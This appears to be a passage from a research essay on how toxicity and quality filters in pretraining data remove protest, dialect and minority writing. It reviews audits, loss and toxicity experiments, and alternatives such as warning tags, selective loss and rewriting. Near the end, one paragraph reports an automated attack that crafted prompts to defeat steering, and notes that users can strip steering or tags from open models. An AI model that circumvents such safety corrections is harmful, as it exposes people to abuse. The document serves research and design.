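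The case for removing intolerant text is stronger than the case for removing uncivil text, because intolerant text is harmful even when it is polite. A model trained to argue politely that people on welfare should not vote could repeat the argument in millions of private conversations, where nobody else is present to object. But a model trained without any examples of the argument may be worse at recognising and answering it, so even intolerant text can be worth keeping in some form.

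## How much text is removed, and what trained models lose

A filter changes the make-up of a corpus when less of one group's text survives than of everyone else's. Suppose that a group writes 100 of the 10,000 documents in a collection, or 1 percent. If a filter deletes 20 percent of the group's documents and 5 percent of the others, it leaves 80 of the group's documents and 9,405 of the others, so the group's share falls to 0.84 percent. In general, if a group has a share p and loses a fraction a of its documents while everyone else loses a fraction b, its new share is

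p′ = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)].

For a small group, this is close to p × (1 − a)/(1 − b), so the result depends on the ratio of the survival rates, not of the deletion rates. In the example, the filter deletes the group's documents four times as often as the others, but the group's share falls by only about 16 percent. If the deletion rates were 0.4 and 0.1 percent, they would still differ by a factor of four, but the share would barely change. A fourfold difference in deletion rates can therefore mean a serious loss or a trivial one.

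### Lower thresholds and several filters

Lowering the threshold deletes more of everyone's text and also makes the distortion worse. Suppose that toxicity scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for the group and for everyone else, and that the group's average is 0.8 standard deviations higher. That gap produces the deletion rates of 20 and 5 percent in the example. Other thresholds give these results:

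| Everyone else loses | The group loses | The group's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 0.95% |
| 5% | 20% | 0.84% |
| 20% | 48% | 0.65% |
| 50% | 79% | 0.42% |

The group's share falls by more than half, even though the ratio of the two deletion rates shrinks from about six to less than two. A developer who looked only at that ratio would conclude that the strictest filter was the fairest.

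The choice of threshold can greatly change how much text a filter removes. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran Perspective on a version of C4 made without the word list. A threshold of 0.95 removed 2 percent of the data, 0.7 removed 14 percent and 0.3 removed 39 percent. In its documentation, Jigsaw recommended thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the developer's goals.

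If a developer runs several filters in a row and each deletes the same proportions of the remaining documents, their effects multiply. Three filters that each delete 20 percent of a group's documents and 5 percent of the others would reduce the group's share of the documents from 1 percent to 0.60 percent.

Filters overlap, so a filter applied after another often has less to remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier compared three toxicity classifiers on the same text. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649, and profanity-check, an open-source classifier used to clean the Pile corpus, flagged 2,155. Profanity-check flagged about 90 percent of Perspective's sentences, so running Perspective after it would remove only about 46 more. Profanity-check and Dolma's classifier overlapped much less. Together they would remove about 3,860 sentences, 46 percent more than Dolma's classifier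 alone.

### Seven filters and the people they remove

These counts come from an experiment in which Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each with about 103,000 English documents. They used a program to find people's names, then looked up each person's gender and origin in a dataset they had built from Wikidata. They called people either Western or post-colonial, and the post-colonial group included minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. An average sample contained about 128,000 mentions. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed, and the figures are the same in the 2025 preprint and the version published in 2026:

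| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Quality filter based on pages upvoted on Reddit | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

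The word lists and toxicity classifiers removed between 0.11 and 4.2 percent of mentions, and most of them removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. With Western and post-colonial people combined, the C4 list removed 4.0 percent of mentions of women and 2.2 percent of mentions of men, while profanity-check removed 0.8 and 0.2 percent. Perspective removed so few mentions that the difference hardly matters. Origin had no consistent effect, since the C4 list removed mentions of Western people more often and Hatebase removed mentions of post-colonial people more often.

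Pornography accounts for part of the gap between women and men. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the lists and classifiers removed, but it wasn't among the five most common for Western women in the whole sample. Among men, the occupations in the removed mentions resembled those in the whole sample. Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge that removing pornography isn't necessarily harmful, but they don't report how large the gap would be if pornography were excluded.

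Other deletions look like mistakes. One of the five most frequent matches for the Hatebase list was "married to", which could appear in any biography. For the C4 list, one of the five was "dick". If the matching ignored capitalization, some of those sentences may have mentioned a man named Dick. That would have raised the removal rate for men and made the gender gap look smaller than it is for the list's other words.

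The quality filters removed far more, between 11.2 and 44.6 percent of mentions, and they removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women. Women accounted for 21.5 percent of mentions in the unfiltered samples. By the published rates, their share would fall to 21.2 percent after the C4 list, but rise to 22.1 percent after the Wikipedia-based filter and 24.7 percent after the Reddit-based one. Using both the C4 list and the Reddit-based filter would probably raise women's share above its level in the unfiltered text.

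Quality filtering may therefore change who appears in a corpus more than toxicity filtering does, because it removes much more text. But the experiment probably understates the effect of word lists, because it used them to remove only individual sentences. When Google's researchers used the C4 list to remove whole pages, they deleted 21 percent of the text, more than the Wikipedia-based quality filter deleted in this experiment.

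The experiment also covers only people well known enough to be in Wikidata, and it counts the people a text mentions, not its authors. These groups can differ a great deal. Reddit's users are mostly men, but the filter based on pages they upvoted removed more mentions of men than of women.

### Whose writing quality filters prefer

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from OpenAI's published description to find out whose writing it keeps. The filter learns which words and short phrases distinguish books, Wikipedia articles and pages upvoted on Reddit from random web pages. They applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, because they could match each school to public data about its area.

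Newspapers scored higher on average in areas with more college graduates (a correlation of 0.30) and more expensive homes (0.27). They scored lower in rural counties (−0.30) and in counties that voted more heavily for Trump in 2016 (−0.33). These correlations are modest, and the factors overlap because cities tend to have more graduates and more expensive homes. But home values, education and urban location each remained significantly associated with the score when the researchers controlled for the others.

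The score also did not align with ratings of news sites' factual accuracy, standardised test scores or literary awards. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that no choice of reference text is neutral, because each favours some people's way of writing.

The filter's effect on value-laden speech is mixed. Using a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, the researchers estimated how each of several features changed the filter's score (0 to 100 percent) with the others held constant. Articles about Trump and the 2016 election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, so the filter does not select against political topics. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9.

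By these estimates, an 800-word article would score about 26 points higher than a 100-word one on the same subject. A tenant's short account of her own eviction would lose points that a long report on housing policy would not, both for being short and for using the word "I".

Some developers, including the Olmo 3 team, now rely more on quality filters than on toxicity filters for web text. When a filter keeps only the highest-scoring pages, even a modest difference in scores between groups has a large effect on whose pages remain. If a filter keeps 10 percent of most people's pages but only 4 percent of a small group's, the group's share of the text falls from 1 percent to about 0.4 percent, well below the 0.84 percent in the first example.

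### What filtering does to a model's predictions

Researchers usually measure what a model has lost by testing how well it predicts a text it has not seen. For a text of n tokens, the model's loss is

L = −(1/n) Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁),

where P is the probability that the model gave to each token w given the tokens before it. Perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 10 equally likely tokens at every step. Lower values are better for both measures.

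In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4 and the same kind of model on three filtered versions of it. They made these versions by deleting every document that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85, 57 and 22 percent of the documents respectively. All three thresholds are below the range that Jigsaw recommended, so the study shows the effects of unusually strict filtering.

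Filtering made the models less toxic. For harmless prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the probability that at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 for toxicity fell from 0.44 to 0.17 with the strictest filter. This measure is partly circular, because Perspective both filtered the training text and scored the continuations, but human raters also found the model's text less toxic.

The cost fell mainly on the kinds of text that the filter had removed:

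| Training text | Loss on the least toxic documents (below 0.1) | Loss on the most toxic documents (0.5 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| C4, threshold 0.2 | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| C4, threshold 0.1 | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| C4, threshold 0.05 | 2.47 | 3.52 |

Even the mildest of the three filters raised perplexity on the most toxic documents by about 70 percent, compared with 3 percent on the least toxic. Perspective scores determined which documents counted as toxic, so the most toxic group also includes harmless text that scored too high. The loss therefore isn't limited to abuse, which people may not mind a model predicting badly.

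Welbl and colleagues tested the models on Wikipedia sentences about different groups. The model trained on unfiltered text predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for sentences about women. Before filtering, sentences about Hispanic Americans had a lower loss than those about European Americans (3.46 compared with 3.68), but filtering raised the loss for sentences about Hispanic Americans more than for any other ethnic group tested.

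Filtering widened an existing gap between dialects. The unfiltered model had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in African American Language (AAL) and 4.77 on tweets in white-aligned English, so its perplexity was about twice as high on AAL. The C4 word list had already removed a lot of AAL before this model was trained, so the study measures only the effect of adding a second filter.

Very strict filtering also made the toxicity score less useful. Of the text the most strictly filtered model produced that scored above 0.5, 30.2 percent contained the word "gay". After strong detoxification of this kind, human raters judged most of the highest-scoring text harmless. Filtering even more strictly to lower the score might therefore mostly train the model to avoid harmless words.

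Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found similar losses without filtering the pretraining corpus. They tried four ways of making GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less toxic after pretraining, all based on comments that crowd workers had labelled for toxicity. One method, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model as it generates text. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing identity terms.

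Their dialect test paired each AAL tweet with an equivalent in white-aligned English, so a difference in subject matter cannot explain the results. GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on the AAL versions, and the ratio rose to almost 400 as the researchers increased the strength of another method, GeDi. That figure probably reflects GeDi more than toxicity labels, since GeDi produces nearly infinite perplexities at its default strength. The study is better evidence that biased labels can harm a model than of how much harm corpus filtering does.

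Both studies used models that are small by current standards. A larger model might learn a dialect from fewer examples, or learn the biases of its corpus more thoroughly. The results of these studies can't show which effect is stronger.

### Models that are worse at recognising abuse

A model trained on little abusive text may also be worse at recognising abuse. Longpre and colleagues tested this as part of a study of 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They pretrained the models on differently filtered text, then trained each one further on the same tasks, so any systematic difference in results had to come from pretraining. The tasks included recognising offensive or hateful statements in three datasets and answering questions from dozens of others unrelated to toxicity.

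Stricter toxicity filters made the models less likely to write toxic text but also worse at recognising it. They made the models somewhat worse at answering ordinary questions too:

| Filter on C4 | Data kept | Change in question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the least toxic text | 92% | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 0 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Threshold 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
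| Threshold 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |

The researchers point out that the losses may come partly from having less training data. But a quality filter that removed more than half of C4 still improved the score by 0.7 percent, and removing the least toxic text improved it by 1.7 percent. The model trained without the least toxic text was also the best at recognising toxicity in every collection.

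Filtering at moderate thresholds probably reduced models' ability to recognize toxicity only slightly. When Longpre and colleagues removed all the books from the Pile, one of its most toxic sources, the models' recognition score fell by 1.3 percent and their toxic output by 6.2 percent. In earlier work by Welbl and colleagues, the F1 score of a toxicity classifier trained on the models' internal representations fell modestly, from 0.78 with the unfiltered model to 0.73 with the most strictly filtered one. Further training on labelled examples may make up for much of what a model missed in pretraining.

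How much text a filter removes can depend on which filters ran before it. Only 0.6 percent of the documents in Welbl and colleagues' version of C4 had a Perspective score of 0.5 or more, but a threshold of 0.5 removed 24 percent of the data in Longpre and colleagues' version. Much of the difference may come from the word list, which had already filtered the first version but not the second. The teams may also have scored long pages differently, and a few long documents can make up a large part of the data.

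Unlike toxicity filters, quality filters made the models better at recognising toxic text but also more likely to write it. This may be because quality filters can increase the share of toxic text. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's experiment, a Reddit-based filter deleted flagged sentences less often than others, so flagged sentences became about a quarter more common in the remaining text. Books may have a similar effect, because they are well written but often contain swearing and sex. This explanation is incomplete, however, because Longpre and colleagues found that removing the highest-quality text also made models more toxic.

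### Adding toxic text on purpose

Most developers now train a model further between pretraining and release, which also affects its behaviour. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic pretraining text makes a model easier to correct afterwards. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content. The share of 4chan posts in the mixture ranged from 0 to 25 percent, in steps of 5 percent.

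The researchers expected toxic text to help because a model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions to store them in. The directions it uses for different concepts therefore overlap. They defined the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept,

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i,

where each v is a direction of length 1. If toxicity overlaps heavily with an unrelated concept, pushing the model away from toxicity damages the other concept too. In a very small model trained on artificial sequences, a pattern became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it.

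The larger models gave some support to this idea. Simple classifiers could detect toxicity slightly more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained with 25 percent 4chan than from the one trained without it. Li and colleagues then applied several corrections after pretraining. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10 percent 4chan, using Perspective's scores from 0 to 100 for text written in response to prompts from two datasets:

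| Correction | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Training on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
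| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from the direction associated with toxicity while it writes. DPO, a method of training on preferred answers, uses pairs of answers in which one has been rated better. Without correction, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model, but each correction in the table made it the less toxic of the two.

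Steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, which makes the steering results less clear-cut. Strong steering harmed the 4chan model more, raising its loss to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the clean one, because their losses were similar (2.85 and 2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 compared with 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 compared with 13.3). DPO provides better evidence for the claim, since it left the two models with nearly the same loss and the 4chan model was clearly less toxic on both datasets.

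With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10 percent of the training data. It rose again beyond that but stayed below the clean model's. Li and colleagues warn that the best proportion will differ for other models. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so the models with more 4chan were also trained on more text overall. They also scored toxicity with Perspective, so the results carry its usual biases.

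The experiment showed that a small model could be trained on rude text without writing like it, provided that developers corrected it afterwards. This weakens the case for deleting angry protest just to keep a model polite. But 4chan posts are a poor substitute for testimony or protest, and Li and colleagues did not test whether the model had learned anything from them except how to represent toxicity.

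### The missing test of moral judgement

None of these training experiments measured whether filtering changes a model's moral judgements. Welbl, Xu, Longpre, Li and their colleagues each measured some combination of toxicity, prediction, writing quality and task performance, while the 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues trained no models. The claim that filters distort what a model learns about right and wrong is therefore still inferred from the text the filters delete.

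Longpre and colleagues' finding on toxicity recognition is the closest evidence, since deciding whether a statement demeans a group involves something like a moral judgement. But they first trained the models on labelled examples, so the test measured how well a model learned the annotators' judgements, not how it would have judged the statements without that training. Loss is even less informative, because it only measures how well a model predicts text. A model could predict AAL poorly and still describe a wrongful eviction as a serious injustice, or write fluently about evictions and describe them as nobody's fault.

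A direct test would compare at least three models: one trained on unfiltered text, one on filtered text, and one on text with the same amount deleted at random. After giving all three identical further training, researchers could describe cases such as an eviction to each model and ask how serious the wrong is, who is responsible and what the victims are owed. They could compare the answers with those of people from different groups, including people who have been evicted. A difference between the filtered model and the random-deletion model would be evidence that the choice of deleted text mattered, not just the amount.

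A fourth model could test whether polite text makes up for the loss of angry text. Its corpus would replace the deleted protests with polite versions of the same complaints. If its judgements matched those of the unfiltered model, the anger would have added little that the model needed for these questions. Li and colleagues trained each of their models in under 12 hours on 16 graphics processors, so the experiment may be practical, though a model that small might not give coherent answers to moral questions.

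## Ways to limit abuse without deleting protest

A developer who wants to remove abuse but keep protest can change the filter's labels, the information it receives, its threshold, or what happens to the text it flags. Most experiments test the last of these changes. The evidence for the other three comes more from the known mistakes of existing filters than from trials of better ones.

### Labels for intolerance instead of rudeness

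One way to improve the labels is to score intolerance separately from bad manners. Arnett and colleagues did roughly this with Celadon, a classifier they trained on their labelled books and newspapers, which grades violence and each of four kinds of bias separately. A tenant who swears at a landlord without threatening anybody should score zero in all five categories.

Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, supplied the labels, and the researchers refined its instructions using 15 passages that people had labelled. Using Llama spared annotators from reading a great deal of abuse, but 15 passages are too few to show whether the labels suit any particular community. On new text, Celadon matched Llama's grades with an accuracy of 70 to 75 percent, weighted because high grades are rare. This doesn't show how often Celadon would agree with the people whom the bias targets.

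A separate score also doesn't protect people who quote abuse to condemn it. Perspective's "identity attack" score wrongly flagged as much counterspeech as its toxicity score did. The labelling instructions have to explicitly exempt quoting or condemning abuse.

The instructions given to a model that scores text can also reintroduce standards of politeness. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had language models score web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). Their scale gives a 3 to prejudiced remarks "without aggressive intent" but a 4 to strong profanity directed at people, so a polite essay claiming a minority is inferior could be rated safer than the tenant's swearing. A worked example in the instructions gives a 4 to a sentence calling for the government's overthrow because its members "are all corrupt and don't care about us". The stated reason for the score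 is that the sentence advocates an illegal act, but the sentence doesn't mention violence and could come from someone living under a dictatorship.

Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to define toxicity with affected communities and to preserve the disagreements between them. They also want the score to reflect how much people agree, not how confident the model is. If seven members of a group and three outsiders rate a post containing a reclaimed slur, and only the outsiders find it toxic, the average score of 0.3 looks like mild disagreement. Separate scores of 0 for members and 1 for outsiders show that the answer depends entirely on who is asked, though the developer still has to decide whose answer should count.

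Recruiting annotators from targeted groups means asking people to read abuse aimed at them, and publishing their demographics puts their privacy at risk. Their labels also won't always give a clear answer. In the 2026 study of reclaimed slurs, the community annotators barely agreed with one another.

### Speaker and context

Hartmann and colleagues also ask that a successor accept information about who is speaking, who is targeted and what came before. If that information is missing, the tool should report the gap instead of scoring the text without context. This would be especially useful for web text, which often doesn't identify the speaker or addressee. A developer could then send such text to a reviewer or choose a treatment less drastic than deletion.

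Classifiers can use some context without identifying anyone. On a forum page, for example, a classifier could read each reply together with the post it answers. This context didn't make classifiers more accurate in Jigsaw's experiment, but newer language models may use it better.

Using information about speakers has a more serious drawback. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that it would mean holding more personal data about the people least able to bear the risk.

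An easier change is to filter each passage separately, so that one furious paragraph doesn't determine the score of a whole memoir. Maini and colleagues' method allows that problem for one of their classifiers, because they split long texts into chunks and gave the whole text the highest score of any chunk. Word lists have the same problem, since a single listed word can exclude a whole document.

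### What equal error rates cost

Before using a filter, a developer can measure its false positive rate for different dialects and identity terms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collection contains 1,000 texts from one group and 10,000 from everyone else, and that 5 percent of each are abusive. Toxicity scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Harmless texts average 0.8 for the group and 0 for everyone else, and abusive texts average 2.5 for both. With a single threshold of 1.645, the filter deletes 20 percent of the group's harmless texts and 5 percent of everyone else's. The table compares this with three alternatives:

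| Threshold | Group: harmless texts deleted (of 950) | Group: abusive texts kept (of 50) | Others: harmless texts deleted (of 9,500) | Others: abusive texts kept (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 for everyone | 189 (20%) | 10 (20%) | 475 (5%) | 98 (20%) |
| 2.445 for the group, 1.645 for others | 48 (5%) | 24 (48%) | 475 (5%) | 98 (20%) |
| 2.445 for everyone | 48 (5%) | 24 (48%) | 69 (0.7%) | 239 (48%) |
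| 1.645 for the group, 0.845 for others | 189 (20%) | 10 (20%) | 1,891 (20%) | 25 (5%) |

Raising the threshold only for the group equalises the false positive rates. It keeps about 140 more harmless texts and lets through 14 more abusive ones. Whether that is a good exchange depends on the abuse and who suffers from it. If the group consists of texts that mention Muslims, for example, the extra abuse is probably aimed at Muslims, the people the change was meant to help.

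Lowering the threshold for everyone else also equalises the error rates, but it saves none of the group's texts and deletes about 1,400 more harmless texts by other people. Equal error rates are therefore a poor goal unless the developer also caps them.

The filter would miss less abuse if the classifier added 0.8 to all the group's scores, including those of abusive texts. The higher threshold would then only cancel the bias, and the filter would miss 20 percent of the group's abusive texts, the same share as for everyone else. So a developer needs labelled examples of both harmless and abusive text from each group to find out how much abuse equal treatment would let through.

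Separate thresholds also require the developer to know which group each text belongs to. Texts that contain an identity term are easy to find, but models that detect dialect are often wrong. Correcting the classifier's scores is better where possible, because it doesn't require sorting people's writing by group.

### Reading what the filter would delete

Developers can find many of these errors by reading a sample of the flagged text. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues did this in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) for a filter they had designed at Cohere, a language model company. They wrote short statements typical of the views they wanted to remove, such as a white supremacist slogan. A language model then estimated how likely each statement was to follow the opening of a web page, and the filter flagged pages where such a statement was likely.

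Eleven Cohere employees labelled samples of the pages that the filter proposed to delete and to keep:

| Evaluators' label | Proposed for deletion | Proposed to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.4% | 0.7% |
| Counterspeech, or discussion of a sensitive topic without harmful views | 5.9% | 0.8% |
| Harmless | 83.2% | 92.7% |
| Unreadable or not in English | 1.6% | 5.9% |

The pages proposed for deletion appear to be the highest-scoring tenth. If so, and if the samples are representative, the filter would have removed 61 percent of the harmful pages but also 45 percent of the counterspeech and discussion. The researchers instead chose a higher threshold that removed only 3.7 percent of the data, and the table doesn't show what that smaller part contained. They recommend that people always evaluate such a filter before using it, and warn that someone could choose the statements in order to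 delete political opposition.

Maini and colleagues propose that every dataset come with a "data safety report card" showing how the safety scores are distributed and how often phrases from 14 categories of harm appear. The card describes the text that remains, but not the text the filter deleted or who wrote it. The list of phrases includes "mob lynching", which a history of lynching would almost certainly contain. A more useful card would add false positive rates by dialect and identity term, with a sample of the deleted text. Keeping removed documents as a separate subset, as the Tucano team does, makes this possible.

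The other requirements that Hartmann and colleagues set for Perspective's successor would make such checks repeatable:

- Every result should name a fixed version of the tool, so that others can reproduce it.
- The developers should state what the tool measures and where that stops applying.
- They should test each language separately. In one study, Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.
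- The model, its training data and the annotation instructions should be open to outside auditors, who should publish what they find and what changed as a result.
- The tool should be independent of any company and of the models it evaluates.
- Several institutions should pay for it, so that it can survive if one withdraws.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, no available classifier comes with both fixed versions and a clear statement of what it measures. Funding is another obstacle, because research grants run out long before a tool like this stops needing maintenance. But transferring a tool to another organization can work. In 2022, Meta handed Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to the non-profit MLCommons instead of closing it.

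### Keeping flagged text in the training data

Even a better classifier will make mistakes, so what happens to a flagged text matters. The table shows what each treatment would do to the invented protest "Those bastards put a family of five on the street in January, and they knew it" if a filter wrongly flagged it:

| Treatment | What the model reads | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | Nothing |
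| Warning tag | The whole sentence, with a warning | The sentence, but as something to avoid |
| Selective loss | The whole sentence | Only the unflagged text around it |
| Token-level removal | The sentence without "bastards" | The sentence without "bastards" |
| Rewriting | A calmer version | A calmer version |
| Correction after pretraining | The whole sentence | The sentence, until later training discourages it |

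Arnett and colleagues' pipeline adds up Celadon's five grades for each text and leaves most texts with a total of up to 3 unchanged. If the total is 4 to 6, or any single grade is 3, Llama adds a content warning that explains why the text may be harmful or states that it isn't. The pipeline rewrites only texts with a total of 7 or more. These thresholds are much more lenient than the one the Apertus team applied to the same labels.

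An account of a massacre can therefore get a warning for its violence, but it isn't rewritten unless it also scores for bias. Under the same scoring, a call to kill members of one ethnic group could get 3 for race and 3 for violence and keep its original wording. The paper tests the classifier but not a language model trained on the treated text, so the effect of the warnings is unknown.

Maini and colleagues trained models with a special warning marker inserted at random places in unsafe text, making up 5 percent of its length, and never in safe text. When the finished model writes, a search procedure compares possible continuations and discards the half most likely to be followed by the marker. This way, the model can learn from the tagged text and still avoid writing like it. Adding the tags only during later training worked much less well.

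An older method tags each text with a toxicity score or a plain-language label. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, these tags roughly halved the clean model's toxicity score on ToxiGen, to 22.0 and 19.0, but lowered it only slightly on RealToxicityPrompts, to 28.3 and 30.1. How well tagging works evidently depends on the prompts.

Selective loss changes what the model gets credit for predicting. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, minimise

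L = −Σ [(1 − lᵢ) log pᵢ + lᵢ f(pᵢ)],

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i after reading everything before it, and lᵢ is 1 if a classifier has flagged the token and 0 otherwise. In the masked version, f is 0, so the model gets no practice in producing flagged tokens. The other version sets f(pᵢ) = log(1 − pᵢ), which penalises the model for expecting them. In both, the flagged text stays visible while the model learns to predict what follows. On a forum page, it would read an insult and learn to produce the reply, provided that the classifier had not flagged the reply too.

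The researchers tested this on the last 4 billion tokens of OLMo-1B's training, replacing about 5 percent of them with Reddit posts that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. Both versions recognised toxic comments better than a model trained on the posts in the ordinary way, and wrote much less toxic text. A model trained only on the harmless sentences from Reddit got no better at recognising toxicity, so the improvement seems to have come from the flagged sentences.

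The penalty did more damage than masking when the classifier was wrong. It raised perplexity on harmless Reddit text to 17.9, compared with 17.1 for masking, and the researchers applied it only to the highest-scoring sentences because false positives hurt the model. Masking is therefore safer for protest. But even with masking, a model that is never trained to write angry protest may be less help to someone writing a furious letter to the council.

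Token-level filtering removes individual words or word fragments instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford tested two forms on medical text, one that resembles masking and one that replaces each flagged token with a placeholder. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the placeholder version predicted medical text as badly as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. Removing tokens also preserved more of the models' ability in biology, a neighbouring subject that the researchers wanted to keep, than removing documents did.

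Deleting only the listed words, rather than whole pages, could preserve much more of long texts. If each page removed using the C4 list contained ten listed words, deleting only those words would have removed about 0.7 percent as much text. The clinics' advice and the essays on sexuality would have survived with gaps, but so would the pornography and any abuse phrased without the listed words.

Rathi and Radford explain that their medical results may not carry over to toxicity. A model trained without medical text can recognise the subject by its unfamiliar vocabulary. Toxic text mostly uses words that also appear in harmless sentences, so the model has to recognise how they are used. Rathi and Radford's filtered models were also poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, both of which had been filtered out. If a filter removed slurs everywhere, a model might similarly fail to distinguish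 an attack from a victim's account of one.

### Rewriting the claim without the anger

Maini and colleagues used a language model to rewrite unsafe web text with scores of 1 to 3 as podcasts, textbook chapters, conversations and other educational formats, producing a very large dataset. They turned text with a score of 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then turned those conversations into moral lessons.

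They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures and measured how often each complied with harmful requests:

| Training text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The full method, with warning tags | 8.4% |

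These figures come from models that had received safety training and then further training on school mathematics. Before the mathematics training, all of them refused nearly every harmful request. The result suggests that keeping only the safest pretraining text can make safety training less durable. Average scores on general ability tests hardly changed.

Rewriting can preserve a claim while removing its anger. The instructions for the podcast format specify a "calm, thoughtful" treatment and a positive ending. A rewrite of the protest about the eviction might describe a family losing its home in winter and add that housing disputes are hard on everyone. It would keep the event but lose the accusation that the people responsible knew what they were doing. If Srinivasan is right that anger is a way of appreciating an injustice, the calmer version also loses part of the moral judgement.

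The paper's example shows that rewriting can remove information even from an unemotional text. The original caption describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with two of the Black victims still hanging, and adds that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a mother tells her child that people "did very hurtful things to others" and blames racism. The part of the conversation printed in the paper adds a moral judgement but leaves out the victims' race and the cards' popularity as souvenirs, which shows how acceptable the murders were to the people who bought them.

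Protest with a higher score would change even more. The call to overthrow a corrupt government got a 4, so this method would turn it into a request that an assistant refuses. Arnett and colleagues instruct their rewriting model to keep the original style, tone and word choice as far as possible, which should preserve more of the protest.

None of these studies of tags, selective loss, token-level filtering or rewriting tested its method on minority dialects, reclaimed slurs or protest. Maini and colleagues came closest, giving their models 300 harmless requests about subjects that seem dangerous or controversial. They report no increase in refusals on these requests, although their introduction mentions a modest one. The selective loss study also took its labels from Dolma's toxicity classifier and used Perspective to evaluate the results, so its method could repeat the mistakes of both.

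### Later correction and the case for deletion

The least disruptive option is to leave the text alone and correct the model afterwards. Li and colleagues found that including some toxic text in pretraining made the model easier to correct. They also tested the correction, called steering, against prompts that an automated attack had designed to defeat it. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80 percent of the time, both on a model trained with 10 percent 4chan posts and on one trained without them. Strong steering reduced the rate to 38.5 percent on the first model and 46 percent on the second. Correction therefore helps, but a determined user can often get around it.

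One reason to delete some abuse before training is that later training may never entirely remove what a model learned from it. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which introduced the collection of the same name, reports that further training on non-toxic text made models less likely to write toxic text unprompted, but that prompts could still elicit it. Anyone who downloads an open model can also remove the steering or manipulate its tags, but they can't restore deleted pages to its pretraining.

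Deletion also takes little computation and is simple to implement, since a developer needs only a score for each page and a threshold. Celadon classified 100,000 texts in 5 minutes on one processor, while Llama took 205 minutes to annotate as many. Rewriting also requires a language model to produce new text, and selective loss requires a label for every token and a change to the training program.

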